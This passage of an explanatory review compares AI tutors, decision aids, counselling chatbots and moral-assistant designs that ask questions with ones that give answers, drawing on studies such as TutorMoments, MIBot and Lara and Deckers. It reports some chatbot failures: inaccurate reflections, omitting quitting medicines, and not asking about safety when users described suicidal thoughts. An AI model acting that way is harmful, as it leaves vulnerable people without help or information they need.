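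Zhang and colleagues' test, TutorMoments, measures whether a tutor gives the right amount of help at the right time. Many other tests reward a tutor for never giving answers, even when the student needs one. For TutorMoments, experienced teachers read transcripts of real online mathematics tutoring and marked moments when a student needed support or was ready for a harder challenge. An AI tutor then took over for three replies, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the student. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the tutor had done what the teachers recommended without helping too much.

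Each tutor had either a plain prompt, which only asked for great tutoring, or a detailed one, which explained when to support students and when to challenge them. These are the shares of moments that each tutor handled well:

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Challenge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 85.8% | 20.8% | 83.1% |
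| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 83.1% | 8.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 89.6% | 22.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% | 88.5% | 15.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT 5.5 | 26.9% | 77.3% | 4.6% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% | 71.2% | 8.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18.1% | 73.8% | 2.3% | 40.4% |

The human tutors in the original sessions scored 45.8% for support and 18.2% for challenge. *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary by the Allen Institute for AI, warns that these scores do not show that AI tutors are better than human ones, because the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better.

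The detailed prompt made a big difference, but it also roughly described what the test measured. The models mostly responded by asking students to explain their answers, about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. The human tutors were much more likely to let students work alone.

The scores also depend on which models play the student and do the marking. When Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments with Gemini models in both roles, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48% for challenge with a plain prompt, instead of 20.8%. The models' ranking seems more reliable than the percentages, because Claude Opus 4.8 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash on challenge and lost to it on support in both versions. Zhang and colleagues' marking was weakest on challenge, where Claude Opus 4.8 detected only 55% of the cases teachers had described.

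*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) objects that such tests leave out the student's side of the conversation and are designed as if student and chatbot shared the goal of getting the student unstuck. A real student may just want to finish the homework. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated students learn unnaturally well, and that they have not yet checked whether higher-scoring tutors teach real students more.

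Pisan plans a trial that could help answer this. Some students will have no tutor, some will have the supervised tutor, and others will have the same tutor with full explanations unlocked. Two weeks after each unit, all will take a test without AI. Unlike most of the classroom trials so far, this one would compare an AI that withholds the solution with one that can give it.

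## Decision aids that ask instead of recommending

A clinician choosing a treatment needs to get this decision right, and advice can help. A tutor can let a student get one equation wrong, because the aim is for the student to solve the next one alone. In MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, 67 people judged news headlines and images over four weeks, and they were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news in sessions when a chatbot assisted them. A decision aid that only asks questions takes up its users' time and may leave out information that they lack and the AI could have provided.

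The main argument for asking anyway is that people are prone to accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong (overreliance). *Show me the evidence* (2026), an article on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most remedies into two groups. Some get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is, for instance by showing how certain it is. Questions mostly belong to the first group. But people also reject correct advice (underreliance), and a question that made them more sceptical of everything would reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

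### A flawed argument, explained or questioned

A 2022 system by Reicherts and colleagues, mentioned in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), probed users' reasoning with questions and did as little of the analysis as possible. But later work usually starts from the experiment in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements about socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some people got no feedback, some got an AI's verdict with an explanation, and others got the relevant information turned into a question from the AI.

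Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!*, a short summary of the experiment, gives an example. In one statement, the evidence given for the claim that violent video games cause aggression was a player who stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. An explanation of the flaw might be that one aggressive player tells us little about players in general. The question was whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

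People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. For the video game example, Business Digest reports that half of the participants accepted the argument when they read it as a statement, while 70% spotted the flaw when they read the question. It does not say whether the first figure is for people who saw an explanation or people who saw no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, puts the number of participants at 210 and adds that the questions made people keener to check other sources.

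However, the AI in this experiment was always right. Anyone who believed its explanations would have got those statements right, so the explanations must have failed to persuade quite a few people. Perhaps people dislike being told that an argument for their own side is bad, and resist less when they find the flaw themselves. If so, the questions helped mainly by reducing underreliance on the AI. The experiment can't show what happens when the AI misreads an argument, and a leading question based on a mistake might mislead people just as effectively.

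The gain was also on flawed statements. A question like "Does this mean that anyone who plays will be aggressive?" almost tells people to answer no. If such questions only made people more suspicious, people would start rejecting valid arguments too.

Later experiments have tested AI questions about longer texts and people's own opinions. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacious passages in online texts and suggests questions about them. The tool's 18 test users paid more attention to what they read, but some disliked it because it didn't suit their reason for reading or the way they liked to think. In *Beyond argumentation*, an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their political positions. People with extreme views on abortion, handguns and voter ID became more moderate than those whose grammar the AI had corrected. This is little evidence of whether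 people judge arguments more accurately, because moderate opinions aren't necessarily better reasoned.

### Choosing a meal for someone with diabetes

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) set a harder test by using an AI that was sometimes wrong. The 108 participants, none with medical expertise in diabetes, saw 20 pairs of meals and chose which meal in each pair would better keep blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. They made each choice three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally with one of six extra aids, such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence level or a set of questions about how parts of each meal would affect blood sugar. Eighteen people used each aid.

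The first two answers show how people used the bare recommendation:

| After seeing the AI's choice, people | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| kept a right answer | 1,131 | 109 |
| changed a right answer to a wrong one | 62 | 94 |
| changed a wrong answer to a right one | 200 | 19 |
| kept a wrong answer | 281 | 264 |

In 203 cases, people chose the right meal by themselves and the AI then suggested a wrong one. They switched to the AI's choice in 94 of those cases (46%), which is clear overreliance. But in three times as many cases (281), people kept a wrong answer after the AI had suggested the right one.

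People chose the right meal 65% of the time alone and 68% of the time after seeing the AI's choice. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 78% of the time. To match that, an aid that asked questions instead of recommending a meal would have had to improve on people's accuracy alone by about 13 percentage points, and by more if the AI were more accurate.

"Right" here means matching a formula. Chen and colleagues counted a meal as balanced if protein supplied 20–32% of its calories and fat 20–35%, and a balanced meal always beat an unbalanced one. A meal with 45% of its calories from carbohydrates could therefore beat one with 25% if the second had too much protein. Someone who reasoned sensibly about carbohydrates would sometimes have lost a point. This may partly explain why people had already picked the same meal as the AI, before seeing its choice, in 283 of the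 486 cases where the AI was wrong.

The effect of the questions is much less clear. In one passage, Chen and colleagues report that questions significantly improved people's ability to follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. They give no figure for the improvement or for how often people still followed wrong suggestions. In another passage, they report that questions made people worse at this but improved their decisions. Their test found no significant improvement in accuracy (p = .302). The result is weak evidence because the study had only 18 participants and the two passages disagree about the direction of the effect.

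The design has a further problem that affects all six aids. Everyone had an aid for their third chance to answer, with no unaided group for comparison, so some people may have improved simply by looking again. Others may have stopped thinking. One participant, who had a different aid, said they had already made up their mind "by the third phase."

The participants' comments are more informative about how questions might work. One person found the AI unreliable because it kept mentioning pizza when there was clearly none on the plate. A bare recommendation would have hidden that mistake. But losing trust in an AI is easier than working out which of its suggestions to reject. Another participant wanted to choose the other meal because of the same mistake, even though the AI could have misidentified a food and still picked the better plate.

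Showing confidence levels without asking questions had a clearer benefit. People who saw the AI's confidence and an estimate of their own confidence made significantly more accurate choices (p = .004).

### Questions for back specialists

Clinicians know far more about their patients than Chen and colleagues' participants knew about diabetes, so a question might remind them of something the software has missed. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built to explore this. The prototype copies a system that clinicians already use to predict how likely each of three treatments for chronic low back pain is to succeed, and adds five questions.

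One of the five questions comes from asking what would change the prediction:

1. The clinician selects a treatment, such as surgery, and chooses to look for a higher or lower predicted success rate.
2. The software recalculates the prediction for every possible combination of patient details.
3. It looks for the smallest change in those details that has the largest effect on the prediction.
4. It turns that change into a question.

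For one patient, the software predicted that surgery had a 23.4% chance of success. It then asked whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the prediction to 46.3%. A clinician might respond by talking to the patient about those expectations, or by trying another kind of therapy before considering surgery.

This question shows the clinician which factor the prediction depends on, and how much. It could also mislead, because hope can predict recovery without causing it. Patients may be hopeful because their condition is milder, in which case persuading a pessimistic patient to expect recovery would make the prediction more favorable but might do less for the patient's back.

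The other four questions were simpler. One was whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. Another was when and where on the spine an earlier operation had taken place. The remaining two were how confident the clinician was and whether the prediction had changed their initial judgement.

Fischer and colleagues showed the prototype to six spine specialists, who generally thought the questions would not help them reflect on their own decisions. They already routinely considered previous operations, and thought the patient's age less important. But they could imagine the questions being useful as reminders, for instance at the end of a long day, or as a way to start a discussion with a patient. They also thought novices might learn how the software works and rely on it less blindly. For example, the software lowers its prediction for surgery if the patient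 has had an earlier operation, but a specialist may consider an operation from 20 years ago negligible.

This resembles the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners becomes redundant as they gain experience. But the specialists were guessing about novices, none of whom tried the prototype, and nobody measured whether it changed a decision.

From the interviews, Fischer and colleagues drew five conditions for an effective question:

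- It fits the context.
- It raises something outside the clinician's standard reasoning.
- The clinician can answer it and act on the answer.
- It comes at the right time.
- It isn't too demanding.

The second condition is difficult to meet, because the software has to identify what a good clinician would overlook. The prototype's questions were written in advance, and Fischer and colleagues are now trying to generate more varied ones with a language model. They first use a technique called LIME to estimate how much each patient detail counted for or against the prediction. The language model then receives the details on each side and writes a question, such as why the clinician would choose a treatment despite the details that count against it. A few of these questions mentioned things that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. In a clinic, such a question could send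 someone looking for a test result that has no bearing on the decision.

### Questions combined with expert knowledge

A career decision has no formula for the right answer and no prediction to show beside a question. Park and colleagues designed Thinking Assistants, which combine questions with the kind of knowledge an expert adviser has. As the opening section described, people weighing professional success against work-life balance gave more reasons when a chatbot both asked questions and gave advice than when it did only one.

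The chatbots' replies suggest why. When one participant asked how to decide, the chatbot that only asked questions asked which values were most important to them. The chatbot that only gave advice sent a six-point list that included thinking long-term and assessing their support system. The chatbot that did both suggested working out what they would compromise on, at least in the short term, and then asked which aspects of their life were non-negotiable. This question is easier to answer than the one about values because the advice has given the person a way to approach it.

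The length of the messages may also have mattered. Eight of the 20 people who got only advice complained that the messages were too long and full of information, compared with 3 of the 19 who got the combination. A chatbot that gave one short piece of advice at a time might have done better than the six-point list, even without questions.

Park and colleagues then built Gradschool.chat, a Thinking Assistant for people choosing a research direction. Each version draws on the expertise of a particular professor. The software either probes the user's interests or answers their question, and usually ends with a question either way. A separate "safety bot" checks facts about the professor's field.

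Over 223 conversations, users responded positively to about 65% of the assistant's replies. Most treated it like any other chatbot and expected direct answers. Those who kept expecting them found it less helpful and engaged about half as much as those who went along with the questions. Park and colleagues see this expectation as a habit picked up from other chatbots. That may be true, but someone who only wants to know what a professor works on also has good reason to leave once they find out. The deployment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the questions led anyone to a better choice of research.

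### Questions that make people check less

Asking people questions can also increase overreliance. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before an assistant made a recommendation, and the others got one straight away. Each participant made three decisions, and in two of them the recommendation broke one of the requirements they had started with.

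In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. If they prefer an installer, it would be a mistake to recommend one who can't come until the following week, because that would respect their preference but miss the deadline.

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other group. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision they had been asked about. Their general trust in the AI was no higher than the other group's, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem. Asking people about their habits would not have revealed it either, since 143 of the 180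 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

This was partly reasonable, because the recommendations that followed questions were tailored to people's preferences and left less to change. Zheng and colleagues deliberately tested the questions and the tailoring together, because users encounter them together, and either could have reassured people. But neither justifies accepting an installer who comes too late.

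Asking a question after the recommendation, such as whether the installer can come before the deadline, might work better. This is closer to what Danry and colleagues tested, because it directs attention to the flaw. But their AI always had information about where the flaw was. An assistant that could detect that it had overlooked the deadline could find another installer instead of asking. One that couldn't detect this could still ask the user to check every requirement every time, but the spine specialists had little use for routine questions like those.

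## Counselling and coaching, from Rogers to chatbots

An assistant recommending a smart lock can check whether the installer will come in time, but it can't look up whether a smoker wants to quit, because the smoker may not know. Many smokers want both to stop and to carry on, and only they can decide which matters more. Counsellors have long worked with people in this position, and some are as firm about not giving advice as any AI tutor is about not giving solutions. Chatbots have imitated counsellors' methods since the 1960s. In trials, people have felt more confident after using these chatbots, but there is much less evidence that they changed their behaviour.

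### Why Carl Rogers gave no advice

Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred counselling, thought that the counsellor had no answer to withhold, because clients know more about their own inner lives than any professional can. Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, set out six conditions that he expected to bring about change in most clients:

- The counsellor treats clients as responsible for themselves and lets them keep that responsibility.
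- The counsellor relies on the client's own drive to become mature and independent.
- The atmosphere is warm enough for clients to express any feeling, or to keep it to themselves.
- Any limits apply to behaviour, such as the length of a session, and not to attitudes.
- The counsellor uses only techniques that convey understanding and acceptance.
- The counsellor avoids questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance.

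Under these conditions, according to Rogers, clients first express their feelings, including some they had denied. They then come to understand and accept themselves better, choose new goals and start to act on them. In his examples, this took three interviews for a girl unhappy in her dormitory and thirty for a young man close to a schizophrenic breakdown.

Under the last condition, the counsellor may not ask questions or give advice, so Rogers's method is not Socratic questioning. The counsellor's main tool is reflection of feeling, putting into words the attitude behind what the client has just said. Suppose a client says that her mother still rings every night to check that she has eaten. The counsellor could reflect the feeling by replying, "You feel she doesn't trust you to look after yourself," which the client could accept, correct or expand on. Replying "Your mother rings every night"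 would reflect only the content.

Rogers believed that people reach more accurate insights about themselves than a therapist could supply, and that they stop exploring a painful subject before it overwhelms them. He also thought that therapists who take charge deprive their clients of practice. Some psychoanalysts of his time planned the treatment and gave patients directions about their daily lives, and Rogers objected that these patients would not develop their own capacities. The students in Turkey who copied answers from GPT Base lost practice in much the same way.

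Rogers was very sure of all this, and called the client's ability to solve problems unaided a discovery. He cited the psychologist W. U. Snyder, who had analysed a number of cases and found the same sequence of emotional release, insight and positive action in them. But these clients might also have improved with advice, and perhaps sooner. A young minister learning the method, whom Rogers quotes at length, wondered whether it was right "to leave a person helpless, when you might show him the way out". The minister decided that the answer depended on whether one really believes that people can work out their own lives, which is more a conviction than a finding.

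### A program with a therapist's manner

Twenty years later, a computer program held conversations in roughly this style without understanding any of them. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it worked. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, broke the sentence up around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. It could process "It seems that you hate me" like this:

1. It finds the keyword "you" and a pattern that fits the sentence: any words, then "you", then any words, then "me".
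2. It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It throws away the first part and puts the third into the template "What makes you think I … you".
4. It types, "What makes you think I hate you".

The same rule would turn "It seems that you zorp me" into "What makes you think I zorp you".

In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types that their boyfriend made them come here, and ELIZA replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here." Near the end, the user says that their father is afraid of everybody. ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father, and the user answers, "Bullies." The program has no rule for that word, so it goes back to the earlier sentence and asks whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend making them come, which reads like a shrewd connection.

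Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a therapist's manner because therapists can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies the knowledge and insight.

ELIZA followed Rogers's method only loosely. In the sample conversation, 11 of its 15 replies are questions, which Rogers told counsellors not to ask. When it repeats the user's words, it reflects their content but misses the feeling. Rogers also insisted that the method "cannot be a trick or a tool" and works only if the counsellor's acceptance is genuine. A program could not meet that condition, yet its users could still feel heard, so feeling understood is poor evidence that anyone has understood. Someone might still think a problem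 through while typing answers to such a program, and researchers in Toronto later tested something close to this with smokers.

### Motivational interviewing has a direction

Motivational interviewing, which dates from the 1980s, keeps Rogers's careful listening but brings back questions and adds a goal. Counsellors use it with people who are ambivalent about a habit such as smoking or drinking. As *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change, and avoids persuasion and confrontation because they can make people defensive. If the counsellor argues for quitting, an ambivalent smoker is likely to answer with arguments for smoking.

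A session with a smoker might go as follows:

1. The counsellor asks whether the client is willing to talk about smoking.
2. The counsellor asks open questions, which can't be answered with yes or no, such as what the client enjoys about smoking and what they dislike.
3. After each answer, the counsellor offers a reflection. A simple one rephrases the answer, and a complex one adds a guess about what lies behind it. When a user smoked within five minutes of waking, the chatbot in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* replied, "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day."
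4. The counsellor listens for "change talk", meaning remarks in favour of changing, and asks more about it. Remarks in favour of carrying on are "sustain talk".
5. When the client talks more about changing and less about carrying on, the counsellor sums up what the client has said and asks permission to start planning.

The counsellor can also give information, usually in a sequence called elicit-provide-elicit. The counsellor asks what the client already knows about nicotine patches, for example, and whether they would like to hear more. If so, the counsellor explains briefly, then asks what the client makes of it. The chatbot in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* similarly asked permission before telling people what percentage of their age group smoked. It also asked open questions and reflected the answers. Like the combination of advice and questions that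 Park and colleagues tested, this approach gives people information they can reason with.

Rogers said that his method was not "a subtle way of guiding the client" and that he had gradually removed traces of such guidance from his practice. Motivational interviewers do guide their clients, although the client sets the pace and makes the final choice. A counsellor working with a smoker, for example, hopes the smoker will quit and decides which remarks to pursue with that in mind. The objection that questions can steer people therefore fully applies to motivational interviewing.

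*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* cites a 2023 review as showing that motivational interviewing works better than no intervention or feedback for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. This is a weak test, because it does not show that drawing out people's reasons to stop works better than plainly advising them to stop, or than giving them the same amount of friendly attention.

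### Socratic questions in cognitive therapy

Cognitive behavioural therapists use Socratic questioning. A depressed patient might think, "My friend hasn't replied, so she must have had enough of me." The therapist could ask what evidence there is for this, how often the friend has been slow to reply before, and what else could explain it. According to *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, a direct correction may provoke resistance, while a question can help people treat the thought as something to test.

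In 2015 Justin Braun and colleagues reported that therapists' use of Socratic questioning predicted how much patients' depression improved from one session to the next. The link held "above and beyond the therapeutic relationship", according to a passage Butcher quotes in *Simple technique significantly improves depression symptoms*, so good rapport probably doesn't fully explain it. But the finding is a correlation, and a patient who arrives in a slightly better state may be easier to question and may already be recovering.

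Later work has added detail without removing this problem. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning*, studied 55 adults with major depression and found that the link varied with how biased patients' thinking was and whether they took medication, so questioning may help some patients more than others. Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, in *Using Socratic questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, report evidence that a change in patients' thinking explains part of the link, as the theory predicts. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a broader systematic review, found eight studies relating what therapists say to patients' symptoms, with correlations in both directions.

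Braun and colleagues also suggested that the benefits of cognitive therapy last because patients learn to question their negative thoughts and continue to do so after treatment ends. If they are right, patients take over the therapist's job of questioning, which is the kind of independence that designers of Socratic tutors hope for. Researchers could test the idea by giving former patients a new upsetting situation and recording whether they question their first interpretation of it without a prompt.

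### Toronto's smokers

A group at the University of Toronto and the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health has spent several years building motivational interviewing chatbots for smokers. *Engaging Unmotivated Smokers to Move Toward Quitting* (Almusharraf, Rose and Selby, 2020) describes an early one that chose its replies from a script. A week after using it, 97 smokers were on average 0.8 points more confident that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10.

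In *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*, Brown, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested four versions of the chatbot MIBot on 349 smokers. All four asked what people liked most and least about smoking, what they would change, what that change would look like and what steps it would take. The simplest version replied to every answer with a thank-you. The other three used GPT-2, an early language model, to write a reflection, and the last of them also asked follow-up questions.

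| Version | Smokers | Gain in confidence after a week | Empathy rating (out of 50) | Tried to quit, week before | Tried to quit, week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and thanks | 52 | +1.0 | 31.5 | not recorded | 35% |
| With reflections | 98 | +1.2 | 33.1 | 39% | 34% |
| With better reflections | 99 | +1.3 | 35.3 | 26% | 25% |
| With better reflections and follow-ups | 100 | +1.3 | 36.2 | 40% | 38% |

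The comparison nearly separates the effect of the questions from that of the listening, and most of the gain in confidence seems to have come from the questions. People who got only thanks in return for their answers gained almost as much confidence as the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .43 for the fullest version). However, Brown and colleagues tested the versions at different times on different people, without assigning anyone at random.

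The researchers see some sign that reflections helped in other ways, because only the fullest version of the chatbot had a statistically significant rise in how ready people felt to quit. But that rise was 0.4 points, the same as for the version with questions alone. Only the first was significant, mainly because about twice as many people had used the fullest version. There is better evidence that reflections made the chatbot seem more empathetic, although nurses in another study scored 46 for empathy.

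GPT-2 also made mistakes that a simple thank-you would have avoided. Brown and colleagues found poor reflections in about 15% of the conversations. One smoker thought stopping all at once was the best approach, and MIBot replied, "A smoker can't really do that."

Participants' behaviour didn't measurably change. For the three versions with before-and-after figures, the share who had gone 24 hours without a cigarette in the past week stayed about the same or fell slightly. About 70% of all participants said they had cut down in some way after the conversation, but the proportion was similar for every version, and the study had no group without a chatbot. A week may also be too short to show a change, and Brown and colleagues warn that participants interpreted "quit attempt" in different ways.

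Even the gain in confidence may be smaller than it looks. The researchers mostly admitted people who rated their confidence at 5 or lower, then used that same rating as the baseline. As in Lausanne, regression to the mean would probably have raised the average even without a conversation. With all four versions, confidence kept rising during the week after the conversation. People may still have been thinking about the questions, or they may have forgotten their first rating and given a more typical one.

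### From five questions to a free conversation

Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, replaced the script with GPT-4o. Their first prompt was three lines long and told the model to use motivational interviewing. Clinicians read its conversations with simulated smokers and with colleagues playing smokers. The model talked too much, made assumptions about people's smoking, raised the subject too abruptly and started planning too early.

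Under the final prompt, the chatbot had to keep its replies short, talk no more than the client, and get permission before giving advice. It also had to wait for signs of readiness, such as questions about next steps, before proposing a plan. If the client became defensive or hesitant, it had to go back to exploring their reasons. A second copy of GPT-4o checked every reply, and the system regenerated any that seemed to encourage smoking or self-harm.

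The team tested this version on 106 smokers, who typically talked to it for 19 minutes. Their average confidence rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. About 60% became more confident. Judging from the paper, about 14% became less confident, but the figure in Mahmood's thesis on the same study is 20%. The smokers also rated quitting as slightly more important, but the 0.3-point rise in their readiness to start could have been due to chance.

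The average gain of 1.7 points is larger than the 1.0 from the five plain questions. Ali and colleagues caution against comparing their results directly with those of earlier versions, partly because their participants started with lower confidence and so had more room to rise. Their study also had no control group. As a rough benchmark, they cite a study in which human counsellors raised confidence by 2.5 points, though over five sessions and ten weeks.

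Mahmood's breakdown by starting confidence shows why the gain is hard to interpret. The 31 people who began at 0 or 1 gained 2.2 points, the 40 who began at 4 or 5 gained 1.5, and the three who began above 5 lost 1.7. Mahmood attributes the loss to regression to the mean but takes the large gain among the least confident as a sign that MIBot helps them most, although regression to the mean would produce that gain too.

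MIBot followed the rules of motivational interviewing closely. By an automated count, 98% of its utterances were consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations. The count was slightly inflated because it included every question as consistent, while the standard scoring includes only open ones. It also measures the form of the conversation, which ELIZA showed is easier to achieve than understanding.

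The smokers' own words are better evidence. Of their remarks for or against changing, 59% were for it, compared with 53% in the good demonstrations. Research on human counselling links remarks in favour of change to better outcomes. But someone who is asked what they would like to change will usually name something, so part of that 59% may come from the questions rather than a shift in motivation.

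### Trials with a comparison group

Brown and colleagues tested motivational interviewing more directly. They had 153 people use either the chatbot that talked about cigarettes starting the day or one that did not use the method. Both groups became more motivated to quit, and they did not differ significantly in how engaged they were, how empathetic they found the chatbot or how well they felt they worked with it. As in Toronto, having a conversation about smoking seems to have mattered more than the style of the conversation.

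*Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025) describes two other trials, which measured whether people quit. In primary care clinics, a treatment that included a chatbot worked better than usual care, but the difference was at the limit of statistical significance. In a pilot trial of QuitBot, a 42-day programme, 63% of those who completed it had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% of a control group that used a text-message service. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because people who are managing to quit are more likely to finish the programme. QuitBot also offers structured support, so the trial can't show what its questions contributed.

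A larger trial at the University of California, San Francisco, started in September 2025 and aims to enrol 440 smokers. Clinical Trials Finder's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* lists it as recruiting. One group can use a motivational interviewing chatbot for six months, and Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* adds that those who still smoke will get up to two text messages a week inviting them back. Six months is long enough to see whether confidence leads to quitting. However, the programme also teaches ways to quit, so a good result would support the whole programme rather than the interviewing alone.

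### Coaching towards a goal

People who see a coach usually have a goal, unlike the smokers in these studies, who were still deciding what they wanted. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues compared two randomised trials with equivalent designs, one using human coaches and the other a scripted chatbot, each over ten months (*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, 2022). In both trials, people who were coached made significantly more progress towards their goals than the control group.

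That is impressive for a scripted program, but the trials had separate participants, and no one was randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot coach. The evidence that each kind of coaching works is therefore stronger than the evidence that they work equally well. The trials also compared coaching with a control group, so they don't show whether asking works better than telling. A coach that only reminded people of their goals every few weeks might have produced some of the same progress.

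People can respond well to very simple coaches. The review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* describes a Danish experiment with a robot that could only recite prewritten lines and perform choreographed gestures. Participants felt more confident than a control group that they would keep up a behaviour change, especially when the robot showed more emotion. In another experiment, adolescents generally found eight sessions with a scripted chatbot useful. A language model can respond to what a client says, but a trial would have to compare it with a scripted coach, not just with no coaching, to show that this matters.

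Some research focuses on the relationship between client and coach. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to one session with either a human coach or a simulated AI coach, then interviewed 27 of them. Clients described the coach as a guide who helped them plan towards their goal. A good relationship may keep people coming back, but it isn't evidence that they could plan their next goal without a coach.

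Clients who make progress during ten months of coaching do so with help. To measure independence, researchers would have to end the coaching and see whether former clients set themselves a new goal and reach it. The Toronto studies come closer to such a test, because smokers had one conversation with the chatbot and then a week without it.

### When people need an answer

A smoker who has never heard of prescription medicines for quitting won't discover them by reflecting on their reasons to stop, so a counsellor who only asked questions might leave that person relying on willpower. The "elicit, provide, elicit" approach is meant for this situation, because the client hears the fact and still decides what to do with it. Chatbots can fail to mention these medicines even when people ask for information. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites a study by Abroms and colleagues in which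 only 14% of chatbots' responses to questions about quitting mentioned them.

Questions about whether to quit are also of little use to people who have already decided. Brown and colleagues screened out most smokers who were already confident of quitting, because motivational interviewing is meant to resolve ambivalence. Someone who has chosen a date to stop needs help with cravings more than another discussion of what they like about smoking.

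In a crisis, open-ended exploration can be dangerous. Mahmood describes a study that compared general-purpose chatbots with human therapists. When users described suicidal thoughts or severe distress, the chatbots often failed to ask about their safety or encourage them to seek professional help. Those chatbots used older models, and current ones may do better. A helper should ask a clarifying question to find out whether the person is in immediate danger, and should directly advise them to get help, although Rogers's list of things to avoid, taken literally, would rule out both.

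## Moral and personal choices, and whether withholding an answer respects autonomy

Carl Rogers left decisions to his clients because he thought they knew their own lives better than any counsellor could. Moral choices are harder to leave to the person making them, because other people may be affected and because someone can think carefully and still choose wrongly. Several philosophers have proposed AI systems to help people make moral choices, but they disagree about whether the systems should give advice or ask questions. These proposals are mostly untested, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion and memory.

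### What a Socratic assistant would ask

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a voice assistant that would question people about their moral judgements. The user would always answer first and would make the final decision. In between, the assistant would check:

- whether the evidence contradicts any factual claim behind the judgement
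- whether an important word, such as "person" or "death", has other meanings that the user has overlooked
- whether the argument contains a fallacy or relies on principles that conflict
- how the judgement compares with the main ethical theories, common opinion and the law
- whether the user is tired, hungry or somewhere hot or noisy, using data from sensors
- how the user could put the decision into practice

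Some of the suggested questions are open, such as "What makes you think that?" Others are closer to verdicts, such as whether the user is aware that a claim has no scientific basis or that two assertions contradict each other. The assistant would therefore tell people a great deal and would mainly hold back its own view of what they should do.

Lara and Deckers were partly inspired by older teaching software. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and his doctor, and every so often asked the user whether the doctors should let him die. After each answer, it offered information and points of view that might change the user's mind.

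### Whether to take the flight

The rival designs are easiest to compare on a single case. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes an environmentalist who cares deeply about her carbon footprint but also about her family, who live far away. She can afford to fly to see them and has to decide whether she should.

At one extreme, a system could decide for her. Lara and Deckers call this "exhaustive" enhancement. The designers would choose a moral theory, the system would apply it, and she would obey. A utilitarian version might weigh the harm from the emissions against the happiness from the visit and tell her to stay at home.

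Lara and Deckers object that people don't agree on which theory is right, and that the software could contain errors. A system that everyone obeyed would also stop moral opinion from changing, as it might have done with nineteenth-century views on slavery. The environmentalist would be acting on faith and would lose practice in making moral decisions. They also doubt that a computer could respond to new moral facts as a person would, because it lacks emotional sensitivity. That doubt looks weaker now that language models can discuss unfamiliar cases in detail, although this doesn't show that they feel anything. The objections about disagreement and lost practice would apply even to a very capable system.

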